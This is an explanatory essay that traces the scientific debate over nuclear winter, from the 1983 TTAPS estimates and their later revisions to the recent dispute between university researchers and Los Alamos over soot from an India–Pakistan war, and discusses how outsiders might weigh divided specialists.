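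Other questions can't show which group is more accurate. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so they will be right or wrong together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes participants' estimates of the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. If that happened, it would change everyone's view of nuclear war, but if it didn't, both groups would say they had expected that.

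Even if one side clearly did better on the AI questions, much of the disagreement about AI would remain, because an expert could be right that powerful AI comes early and wrong that it kills people. In the later study of AI sceptics and worriers, participants expected the most informative question resolving by 2030 to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. On nuclear extinction, specialists and superforecasters differ mostly about whether people would survive a nuclear war, so none of the 2030 questions will provide much evidence unless such a war happens before they resolve.

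## Do specialists' first estimates hold up? Nuclear winter, 1982 to 1991

Forecasting tournaments record what specialists believe about a catastrophe, but they can't show whether the models behind those beliefs hold up when checked. Models of nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war, have been checked extensively. In 1983 five American scientists calculated that a large war would cool the land by about 35°C. By 1990 the same five had lowered their estimate to an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer. No war has tested either figure, so we can only examine how other specialists judged the first estimate.

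### From bombs to failed harvests

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, break the path from a war to a colder climate into stages. With crop loss added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Weapons explode. Bursts in the air above cities start fires, while bursts at ground level, for example on missile silos, throw up dust.
2. Fires spread. Wind, rain and rubble affect how far they get. In calm weather they may merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides towards a hot rising column.
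3. Fuel burns. A city centre holds far more of it per square metre than a suburb or a forest.
4. A few percent of the fuel turns into smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, which is black and absorbs sunlight. Rain from the fire's own cloud may wash some of it out at once.
5. The smoke rises, first on the heat of the fire and then because sunlight warms the dark particles. Rain normally clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, which starts at about 13 kilometres in northern mid-latitudes, there is no rain and fine particles can stay for over a year.
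6. The smoke spreads and blocks sunlight.
7. The land cools, because soot stops sunlight coming in but lets most of the ground's heat escape.
8. Crops fail from cold, darkness and drought.

Researchers estimate the smoke by multiplying four numbers:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit area × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share of smoke left after rain.

Levi and Rothman's *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists, lists the values behind the 1983 calculation. In that calculation, 228,000 square kilometres burn in the outer parts of cities, with 15 kilograms of fuel on each square metre. Of that fuel, 4.5% becomes smoke, and 75% of the smoke stays in the air. Multiplying these four numbers gives 115 million tonnes of smoke, or 115 teragrams (Tg). City centres add 14 Tg and forests 81 Tg, for a total of 210 Tg. The uncertainties in the four numbers also multiply. When Levi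 and Rothman combined the ranges they considered reasonable, they got a total of anywhere from 4 to 318 Tg.

The share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke is e^(−τ/cos θ), where θ is the sun's angle from the vertical and τ, the optical depth, is the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by the area over which each gram absorbs light. If 210 Tg spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, there are about 0.8 grams above each square metre. Each gram absorbs the light falling on about 2 square metres, so τ is about 1.6. About 20% of the light gets through when the sun is directly overhead, and 4% when it is 60° from the vertical. With a tenth as much smoke, 85% gets through when the sun is overhead.

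### From a smoke problem to a temperature

Levi and Rothman cite two military studies from the 1960s, one for the Hudson Institute and one for the RAND Corporation, that mentioned a possible effect of smoke on the climate. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were the first to estimate how large the effect might be, in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982). They assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest, and estimated that the smoke would reduce noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. They didn't say how this would affect the temperature.

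Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, estimated how far temperatures would fall. People call the paper TTAPS after its authors, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They had studied volcanoes, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, and they realised that burning cities would produce more smoke than burning forests. In their baseline war, 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons, the energy of five billion tonnes of TNT, with a fifth of it aimed at cities and industry. Average land temperature fell to −23°C after about three weeks and stayed below freezing for three months. With dust but no smoke, the land cooled by an average of only about 3°C over the first year.

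The model was one-dimensional, meaning it treated the hemisphere as a single column of air. Smoke covered the whole hemisphere evenly from the start, and there was no wind and no ocean to keep the land warm. The TTAPS group estimated that including the ocean would make the cooling about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts, reducing it from 35°C to roughly 25°C and 10°C respectively.

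Sagan's group had some evidence that its methods worked. Sagan (1983) reported in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, that the group's calculations for past volcanic eruptions agreed well with measurements. But those eruptions had cooled the Earth by only a fraction of a degree, and with dust instead of soot. The agreement was therefore evidence about only one part of the model, for a cooling about a hundredth as large as the one it went on to predict.

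A forecaster relying on precedent alone would have predicted much less cooling. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 put about as much material into the air as a large nuclear war might, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by less than 1°C. Hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests before 1963 had no detectable effect on the climate. These base rates would have reassured the forecaster, probably wrongly. As Sagan pointed out, the tests were spread over many years and took place on deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

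### The hundred-megaton war

Sagan was already famous as an astronomer and broadcaster, and he wanted the finding to change policy. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) began by accepting that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". He then argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, below the level that could set off a climatic catastrophe. He put that threshold, very roughly, at a few hundred explosions over cities.

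His main support was a scenario in which only 100 megatons, 2% of the baseline, fell on city centres and cooled the land almost as much as the baseline did. Sagan described the case as "nominal", meaning it used the most probable values, but Levi and Rothman found that it did not. The TTAPS group had doubled the baseline values for the fuel in each square metre and the share of a city that counts as its centre, and had more than doubled the share of fuel that stayed in the air as smoke. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold.

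With the baseline's values, the attack would have produced roughly 14 Tg of smoke instead of about 135 Tg. A three-dimensional simulation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, included a run with about that much smoke. In that run, only a few places cooled, by a few degrees. The model had just two layers in the lower atmosphere, and models since 2007 have found larger effects from small amounts of soot that reach the stratosphere. Still, the evidence at the time was much weaker for a catastrophe after this attack, the scenario that mattered most for Sagan's policy, than for one after an all-out war.

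Sagan also mentioned the moderating effect of winds and oceans, which he put at 30%, but left it out of the rest of the essay to give "a small margin of safety". He also left out the possibility that smoke might stay up longer than the model assumed, which would have made the cooling worse. But the margin of safety was a choice about how cautious to be, so readers who took his temperatures as best estimates were getting more pessimistic figures.

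The order of publication made matters worse, because Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before the paper came out in *Science*. *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported that the organisers of a conference on the findings had hired a public relations agency for a $100,000 campaign. But almost 100 scientists had gone over the results at a closed meeting in April 1983, so the work had already had some review before the public heard about it.

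The TTAPS calculation covered temperature and light, not human survival. Sagan went further in 1984 and raised the possibility of human extinction. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) recounts that George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sagan had thanked for help with the *Foreign Affairs* essay, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember.

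### What the revisions changed

The Defense Department had asked for a review early in 1983, before TTAPS appeared. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), assumed a 6,500-megaton war and 180 Tg of smoke, with a possible range of 20 to 650 Tg. It also changed the assumptions about rain, which now removed smoke faster near the ground and not at all above 5 kilometres. In the foreword, its chairman describes the report as an interim statement, because much of the basic information "simply does not exist".

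The review was only partly independent. Turco, Toon and Birks sat on its 18-member committee, alongside a Los Alamos scientist and two retired admirals, and the review used the TTAPS model for its one-dimensional calculations. Its agreement that severe cooling was possible is therefore weaker evidence than an independent finding would be.

Three-dimensional models, which include winds and oceans, provided the more informative check. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson ran one at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In their simulations, land between 30°N and 60°N had cooled by an average of 26°C ten days after a July war and 17°C after a spring war. The National Academies report's climate chapter, *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, concluded that three-dimensional models gave a third to a half as much average cooling as one-dimensional models for similar wars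 and seasons, mostly because the oceans warmed the land.

In that simulation the smoke stayed where the researchers had put it and trapped none of the ground's heat. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) drew on a newer version in which smoke moved with the wind, washed out in rain and absorbed some of the ground's heat. Average summer cooling fell to roughly 10 to 15°C, closer to a sudden autumn than to winter. They considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, though they still expected disrupted farming to threaten countries far from the fighting.

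In 1990 the TTAPS group published an update in *Science* that used newer estimates of smoke and replaced the group's single-column model of the atmosphere with other researchers' three-dimensional models. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023), Robock, Xia and colleagues, including TTAPS member Toon, count the update as confirmation that nuclear winter could happen, but it also reduced the group's original estimate of the cooling.

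| | Main change in the model | Cooling of northern land |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | One column of air, no ocean | About 35°C |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Winds and oceans, but smoke fixed in place | 26°C in July, 17°C in spring |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Smoke that moves, washes out and traps heat | Roughly 10 to 15°C in July |
| TTAPS update, 1990 | Newer smoke estimates, three-dimensional models | 10 to 20°C in midsummer, up to 35°C in places |

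The last row helps explain why both sides felt vindicated. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, argued that when properly compared, the new models gave results very similar to the old one's, and cited temperature drops of up to 35°C within a week. His argument is fair for continental interiors under thick smoke, where the Academies also found the two kinds of model comparable. But Sagan had presented the 1983 temperatures as averages for all northern land away from the coasts, and the average drops were two to three times too large.

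Some corrections increased the estimated danger. When Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos let sunlight heat the smoke in their model, some of it rose from below 5 kilometres to between 15 and 25 kilometres, above the rain. Three weeks after a July war, ten times as much smoke remained as in a run without this heating. After a January war, three times as much remained. TTAPS had also assumed that rain from the fires' own clouds would remove 25% of the smoke in most urban fires and 50% in firestorms. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force, found that it removed less than 5% in most of their simulations, which would raise the TTAPS smoke total by about a fifth.

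Estimates of forest smoke, by contrast, fell. TTAPS assumed that 500,000 square kilometres of forest would burn. One detailed study found that an attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000, and put the available fuel at a tenth to a hundredth of earlier estimates. An international review by SCOPE, a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, then raised that study's fuel figure about tenfold. Urban smoke mattered more than forest smoke, but no one had measured it.

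Halving the estimated cooling made less difference to harvests than one might expect. Sagan cited two agricultural scientists who thought that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. The 1990 estimate, an average drop of 10 to 20°C, could still do that if the cold lasted through the growing season. A short cold spell in July or a war in winter would do less damage, so after the revisions, how long the cold lasted and when it came mattered more than how cold it got.

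### Smoke over Kuwait

In January 1991, as a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Sagan warned on the television programme *Nightline* that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high into the atmosphere and have effects like those of the Tambora eruption. He feared for harvests in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, appearing with him, expected the smoke to stay within about a kilometre of the ground and wash out in a few days.

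Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and the last burned until November. Most of the smoke rose to about 3 kilometres, and some to about 6. It darkened the sky at noon and cooled the surface by several degrees in parts of the Gulf, but Asia did not have a year without a summer. Singer's estimate of the smoke's height was too low, but his forecast of the consequences was much closer than Sagan's. Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

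Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and reported the results in *Science* in 1992. The fires gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, less than expected. The smoke was also less black than expected, stayed low, and soon left the air. The wells produced less than a million tonnes of soot in total, whereas in the nuclear winter scenarios, well over a hundred million tonnes of smoke entered the atmosphere within days.

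The fires were a poor test of city firestorms, because hundreds of separate well fires spread across a desert don't create the single rising column that a burning city centre might. The fires were a better test of whether sunlight can lift dark smoke into the stratosphere, since the Gulf has plenty of sun and little rain to wash the smoke out. The smoke didn't reach the stratosphere, although a much thicker and wider cloud might.

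Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that city fires would lift most of their soot into the stratosphere. She also thinks that Kuwait's smoke had a 70% chance of staying low if this is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Because the smoke stayed low, she should lower her estimate from 50% to about 44%. She should lower her confidence in Sagan's public predictions more, because he had applied the theory to a case that it didn't fit.

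Actual firestorms would be better evidence, but there have been few, and people dispute what happened in them. Levi and Rothman give an estimate of 13 kilometres for the height of the smoke over Hamburg in 1943, high enough to reach the stratosphere. Reason put the smoke over Hamburg and Dresden at no more than 10 kilometres and said Hiroshima had no firestorm. Robock and colleagues say it did, and that the smoke reached the stratosphere.

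### Who was the specialist?

Sagan's best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at Livermore and a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but did not deny that a war might cool the climate, arguing instead that nobody knew enough to say.

Teller knew far more than Sagan about nuclear weapons, but the dispute was mostly about smoke, which was outside Teller's field. Sagan and his co-authors had spent years studying particles in atmospheres. Reason reports that one of Teller's arguments was that smoke could hardly stay up for months, because the air holds about 10,000 times more water than the predicted smoke and recycles that water in about a week. This is reasonable for ordinary weather, but the National Academies expected a layer of hot smoke to suppress rain over continents,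 and in the Los Alamos simulation smoke rose above the rain.

Both men also had a stake in the dispute, since Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and Teller's laboratory, Livermore, stood to gain from an arms build-up. Ross finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually supported the nuclear winter hypothesis and those at weapons laboratories have usually criticised it. But employers don't fully explain scientists' positions. Teller was stressing uncertainty about a result that his Livermore colleagues had also reached. In a 1983 internal study, which Portside (2024) describes, they concluded that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C and cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more.

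The people who found the effect were not complete outsiders either. Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years, and he saw that Crutzen and Birks's smoke could cause severe cold. The estimate came from a question about ozone, a specialist in weapons effects and a model built for volcanoes and Mars. Military planners could have asked for it twenty years earlier. Even Reason conceded that the TTAPS team had thought about nuclear war in ways that had escaped Teller and the strategist Herman Kahn. Muench and colleagues, writing for the Air Force, called the consequences "heretofore unrecognized". They also found that later studies predicted less cooling for the same amount of soot, but made it more certain that a war would cause trouble far from the fighting.

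People who agreed that nuclear winter was possible still disagreed about policy. The Defense Department's report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), treated it as another reason to prevent war by maintaining deterrence. *Reason* called for missile defences and newer weapons aimed away from cities. Sagan's and Teller's expertise gave neither of them special authority on this question.

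TTAPS estimated the temperature after an assumed war, which is the kind of conditional claim that Ballantyne thinks specialists are entitled to make. Someone who accepted the estimate in 1983 would have overestimated the average cooling by a factor of two or three, and would still have been about right that an all-out war could ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. Teller's argument suggested waiting for the uncertainty about smoke to be resolved, but that uncertainty remained in 1991.

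## What if the specialists are split? Nuclear winter since 2007

Research on nuclear winter more or less stopped after 1990. When it resumed in 2007, climate scientists had computers that could simulate the smoke for ten years instead of a few weeks, and several of them studied a much smaller war than TTAPS had. They found that a hundred small bombs, exploded over cities in India and Pakistan, could cool the world by more than 1°C. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, found that the same war would have little effect on the climate. Anyone who wants to rely on specialists has to choose between these two groups or find a way to use both.

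### A hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs

In the war that both groups studied, each country explodes 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Brian Toon and Richard Turco, who had both worked on TTAPS, led an estimate of how much soot the fires would produce. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a climate model to simulate the effects of the estimated 5 Tg of soot. The hundred bombs had less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, yet the simulated effects on the climate lasted more than a decade. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the simulation with a newer model and found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years and a loss of 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas.

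These scientists, who work at universities and a civilian research centre, had estimated the soot from data on cities and then chosen a height at which to release it. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) also simulated the fireball and the fire. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, the height they gave for the top of the weather. The table compares the two results, using soot lifetimes from Los Alamos's runs of the climate model for both.

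| | University group | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Soot put into the climate model | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% of its starting mass | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Global cooling | Over 1°C, lasting more than a decade | Much smaller, and detectable for up to five years |

Some of the disagreement is about the term "nuclear winter". The Los Alamos group reported that none of its simulations produced one. Robock and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that a war of this size would not cause a nuclear winter, although it could seriously damage the world's food supply. The groups do disagree about whether the world would cool by a degree for ten years or by much less for a few years.

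### Fuel, fire and smoke

Hess, a retired atmospheric scientist who belongs to neither group, compares the 2014 and 2018 studies step by step in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020). Both groups used the same climate model, so the model isn't the reason their results differ. When the Los Alamos group ran it with the university group's 5 Tg of soot at the same height, they got roughly the same cooling. So the two groups agree quite closely about what the soot would do once it is high in the air, but disagree about how it gets there.

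The height of the soot matters more than the total amount. In the 2014 study, 60% to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos study, most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. Even the university group's soot started below the stratosphere, which begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan, and rose into it only because sunlight heated it. A difference of a few kilometres in starting height can therefore determine whether soot lasts for weeks or for years.

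The groups' estimates of fuel are very far apart. Toon's team took fuel figures for buildings in rich countries, linked them to population density, and halved them for poorer countries. This gave between 126 and 945 kilograms of fuel per square metre for the 50 main urban targets in India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos group used a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because it had good data for such a suburb and partly because people at a weapons laboratory were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen calculated that the suburb had only 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the area they expected a bomb to burn, and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. The university group's best objection seems to be that suburban Atlanta is a strange substitute for the centre of Karachi.

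In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group reran its fire simulation with more fuel. According to Hess, raising the fuel from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 multiplied the soot by about six. A very dense fire uses up the oxygen around it, so extra fuel adds less and less soot.

The Los Alamos group also pointed to an error in the opposite direction. It had assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which it thought was 10 to 100 times too much. Correcting the fuel load raises the original 3.7 Tg to about 22 Tg, and correcting the soot share then lowers it to between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg. So the two groups' original totals, 3.7 and 5 Tg, were close only because Los Alamos had combined very little fuel with an extreme conversion rate. The soot correction is doubtful, though, because it relies on observations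 of burning vegetation, and city fires that are short of oxygen probably turn more of their fuel into soot.

The next question is whether the fires would merge into a firestorm. Hess lists the usual conditions, which come from the mass fires of the Second World War:

- the burning area covers at least 1.3 square kilometres
- half the buildings in it are on fire at once
- there are at least 40 kilograms of fuel on each square metre
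- the wind is below 3.6 metres per second

Toon's fuel estimates put every targeted city above the third threshold. The Los Alamos group conceded that its 2018 fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in India or Pakistan anyway, because most buildings there are concrete. The blast would knock them down and bury much of the fuel under rubble, where it would smoulder. The fire would then form a ring around the ruined centre instead of a single rising column.

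History provides very little evidence about whether a nuclear strike would start a firestorm. Of the two cities hit by nuclear bombs, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain. That gives a forecaster a base rate of one in two, from a time when Japanese cities were largely wooden. Simulations might do better. By late 2019 Los Alamos had simulated a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles and Chicago and had not been able to produce a firestorm in either. But Robock, Toon and Bardeen had complained that the group hadn't shown that its model could produce a firestorm at all. Until the model reproduces a real one, such as Hamburg's in 1943, its failure to produce one in Chicago is weak evidence that one wouldn't form there.

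The Los Alamos simulation also left out moisture. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Smoke from wildfires in British Columbia in 2017 reached about 12 kilometres, and sunlight then lifted it above 20 kilometres within a few weeks. The Los Alamos group agreed that this needs more research, but pointed out that clouds also produce rain, which might wash out more soot than the 20% the university group had assumed. Either effect could be larger. The wildfires show that smoke can get through wet air to the stratosphere, but they don't show that most of a city's soot would.

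The groups disagree less than they seem to about how long the fire would last. Los Alamos simulated 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. According to the reply, paper and other light materials burn first and produce most of the soot that rises high, while furniture and beams smoulder later and their smoke stays low. The simulated fires were dying down after 40 minutes because there was too little wind to spread them. This answer is reasonable for a fire that doesn't spread, but less reasonable for one that keeps spreading to new fuel.

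A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, provided the most useful check. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated individual plumes with a weather model and fed the resulting soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C when the bombs burned dense urban areas, and by little or nothing when they burned suburbs. One team could get roughly either group's answer by changing the fuel. Robock and colleagues also cite detailed simulations of city fires by Redfern and colleagues (2021) as further evidence that smoke would reach the stratosphere, but those simulations were part of the Robock group's own research project.

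Livermore's result suggests that the fuel load is the most important point in dispute. The university group has the stronger argument on this, at least against the 2018 study. But it extrapolates its figures for India and Pakistan from richer countries, and Los Alamos may be right that much of the fuel in a concrete city would never burn properly.

### How firm is the agreement about the climate?

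Robock and colleagues list four later studies that used other climate models, including Livermore's, and got very similar results to theirs for 5 Tg of soot. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) have since got rather different results from a fifth model, a Canadian one, in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. They simulated the release of between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in the earlier studies. With 12 Tg, the world cooled by about 0.4°C in the first two months, then became about 0.4°C warmer than normal in the first northern summer. In years 6 to 15, it was 0.2°C cooler than normal with 12 Tg and 0.6°C cooler with 24 Tg. This is far less cooling per teragram than the university group found.

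The Canadian result may not hold up. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely, and in three of the four scenarios the researchers averaged only three runs. In his published review of the preprint, Robock requested major revisions and asked whether the soot's behaviour was physically realistic. A second, anonymous referee also doubted that the results were robust. Both make good points, and the earlier studies should probably still count for more than the Canadian one.

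But the exchange also shows how few people work on this. Robock was judging a result that conflicted with his own, and in 2013 Toon had reviewed another team's study of a regional nuclear war. This is ordinary in a small field, where hardly anyone else is qualified, but it means that the agreement among published studies is less independent than their number suggests. Robock also objected to the words "low-to-moderate" because any nuclear war would be horrific, which is true but doesn't affect how much soot stays in the air.

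### A war between the United States and Russia

The university group's best-known figure, 150 Tg of soot, is for a much larger war. In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) assumed that the two countries explode 4,400 100-kiloton weapons over urban areas. They rounded an earlier estimate for such a war down from 180 Tg to allow for more rain. They then compared a new model with the one Robock's team used in 2007.

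In both models, the world was about 9.5°C colder than normal a year after the war, and much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. That average includes the oceans, so it isn't comparable with the 1983 figures for land. In the new model, less than 40% of normal sunlight reached the ground for three years. Soot particles stuck together and fell out sooner than in the old model. After ten years, under 2 Tg remained in the air, compared with 19 Tg in the old model, but the worst years were no milder.

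Since both models started with the same 150 Tg of soot, their agreement is no evidence that a war would produce that much. Coupe and colleagues call the number of weapons, their size and their targets the greatest uncertainty. In its 2025 study, a National Academies committee thought it more plausible that each side would use about half its weapons, and took 2,000 warheads as its largest case. If soot scales in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg if all hit cities and 34 Tg if half did. The scaling is crude, but it shows that a good part of the 150 Tg depends on military choices about which atmospheric scientists have no special knowledge.

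In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve because of soot from a nuclear war. Robock and colleagues, who include Xia, report that with 37 Tg of soot, one to two billion people would starve by the end of the second year. With 150 Tg, more than five billion out of 6.7 billion would starve in that time. The United States, Russia and China would each lose over 90% of their people, while Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could feed everyone who lives there now.

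These figures rest on several assumptions:

- people eat all the stored food within months
- international trade in food stops completely
- half of the crops that now feed livestock go to people instead
- survivors get just enough to live on, an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing

Assuming that all trade ends raises the estimated number of deaths, because countries that normally export food keep their surplus while others starve. Assuming perfect rationing lowers it, because real governments would give some food to people who later died anyway. The study also left out shortages of fertiliser and fuel, extra ultraviolet light, and the collapse of governments, all of which would make things worse. Xia and colleagues considered some ways of adapting, such as keeping fewer animals and wasting less food, but found that these helped little in the largest wars. Switching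 to hardier crops would be difficult with only a few months' food in store and too little seed.

Trade matters most in a small war. Another study by members of the group found that 5 Tg of soot would cut the world's harvest of the main cereals and soybeans by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Stocks and trade could absorb most of that loss in the first year. By the fifth, the world would have 13% less maize and wheat available, and 71 countries with a combined 1.3 billion people would have over 20% less. The number of deaths would depend on prices, export bans and aid.

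Robock and colleagues say they lacked the expertise to address social collapse. Their estimate of five billion deaths is therefore best read as conditional on 150 Tg of soot entering the atmosphere and trade stopping. The climate part of the estimate is much better supported than the assumption that no country would sell food to another.

### Employers and motives

Specialists are still divided by employer, as they were in the 1980s, and each side has an explanation for the other's results.

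Ross, a historian who sympathises with the university scientists, thinks the laboratories have an interest in preserving the option of a nuclear first strike. A threat to strike first is less believable if even a successful strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, an outcome university researchers call "self-assured destruction". Ross also complains that the laboratories have far more money than the universities but don't work with them, and that laboratory scientists call the university researchers "the nuclear winter community", as if they were a campaign. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, co-sponsored the 2018 study.

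Scientists at Los Alamos think the university scientists are letting politics influence their work. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist there, told the National Academies committee in September 2023 that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists needed to be "very even handed". He suggested that fear of using the weapons would affect an open, science-minded country like the United States more than its rivals. Ross takes this to mean that moderate estimates should be favored whatever the evidence shows. Dubey didn't go that far, but it is odd for a scientist who wants to keep politics out to bring up the strategic effect of the findings.

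The university scientists are open about their political aims. Robock and colleagues want to abolish nuclear weapons. They presented their results to the diplomats who negotiated the 2017 treaty banning the weapons, and they believe fear of nuclear winter has helped prevent a war. They say the American departments of energy, defence and homeland security all failed to fund them, and that the usual science agencies weren't interested either. Since 2017 their money has come largely from the Open Philanthropy Project. A less alarming result might have made that support harder to renew.

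An outsider can allow for these interests by giving more weight to results that go against them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a war between India and Pakistan would cause strong cooling. She also thinks a weapons laboratory would report strong cooling 60% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A report of mild effects from the laboratory should then lower her estimate to 31%, while a report of strong cooling should raise it to 86%.

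The numbers in the example are invented, but Livermore's 2020 study is close to the second case, because it found strong cooling when dense cities burned. So is the Los Alamos run that reproduced the university group's cooling from 5 Tg of soot. Neither result fits the idea that weapons scientists simply find what suits their employer. Someone who distrusts the universities just as much should apply the same test to them. The university researchers' admission that 5 Tg would not cause a nuclear winter is a small example of a finding against interest.

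### The Academies decline to choose

Congress asked for an independent review in the defence act for 2021. The NNSA paid for it, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee first examined computer models of the fires' emissions using classified information. It then reviewed the unclassified research on everything from targeting to famine, except radioactive fallout, which was outside its instructions. It set out four possible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate their effects.

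The committee considered knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust", and knowledge of the fires, ecosystems and society much weaker. It found that researchers could make reasonable assumptions about the smoke and still get vastly different outcomes for the same war. It gave no verdict on Los Alamos and its critics and, as Ross notes, largely avoided calling some studies more credible than others. It also didn't rank its research recommendations by importance. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

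The report treats severe cooling as an open possibility and recommends outside research. It can't be said to favour the laboratories, though one might have expected it to, given who paid for it.

The mixed committee did not decide which side was right, so both can quote its findings. Those findings add little for someone who needs a probability, but they do confirm that the fires are a much bigger source of doubt than the climate models.

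The United Nations has its own panel, due to report in 2027, which will produce the UN's first study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes the panel's work as part of an international effort to update the science. Since the panel doesn't depend on the NNSA, its agreement with the Academies would add some support to their findings, but it will face the same shortage of measurements.

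### What generalists made of it

Several generalists interested in global risks have tried to turn the dispute into a single estimate. One of them saw it as nearly a yes-or-no question of whether modern cities would produce firestorms, but couldn't find a fair way to weigh the two answers. This analyst instead spread the probability over a range of soot totals and admitted that the result was highly subjective.

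Another analyst reworked the Los Alamos figures. In the 2018 simulation, about 6% of the soot had reached the stratosphere after 40 minutes. The analyst multiplied this by 3.4 to allow for soot that rises later, which gave 21%, or roughly 0.8 Tg. The university group's equivalent is 60% to 70% of 5 Tg, or 3 to 3.5 Tg, so the gap narrows to a factor of about four. The analyst thought Los Alamos might well be right even about larger wars, but still regarded nuclear winter as a threat in case Los Alamos was wrong.

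Generalists added something here by reading the 2019 reply closely. They noticed that Los Alamos had described its simulated fire with the heaviest fuel load as a firestorm, yet little of the soot had risen high. If that is correct, the dispute is less about whether firestorms form than about how well they lift soot. Critics answered that smoke over Hiroshima had risen higher than the simulation would suggest, but a photograph of smoke doesn't show how much soot is in it.

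Generalists added much less when they went on to combine the two views. Suppose one of them takes 150 Tg as the university group's figure for a large war and decides that Los Alamos's methods would give 10 Tg. The ordinary average is 80 Tg. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for quantities that differ by large factors, is 39 Tg. These two answers differ only because of the averaging method, and neither uses any new fact about cities or smoke.

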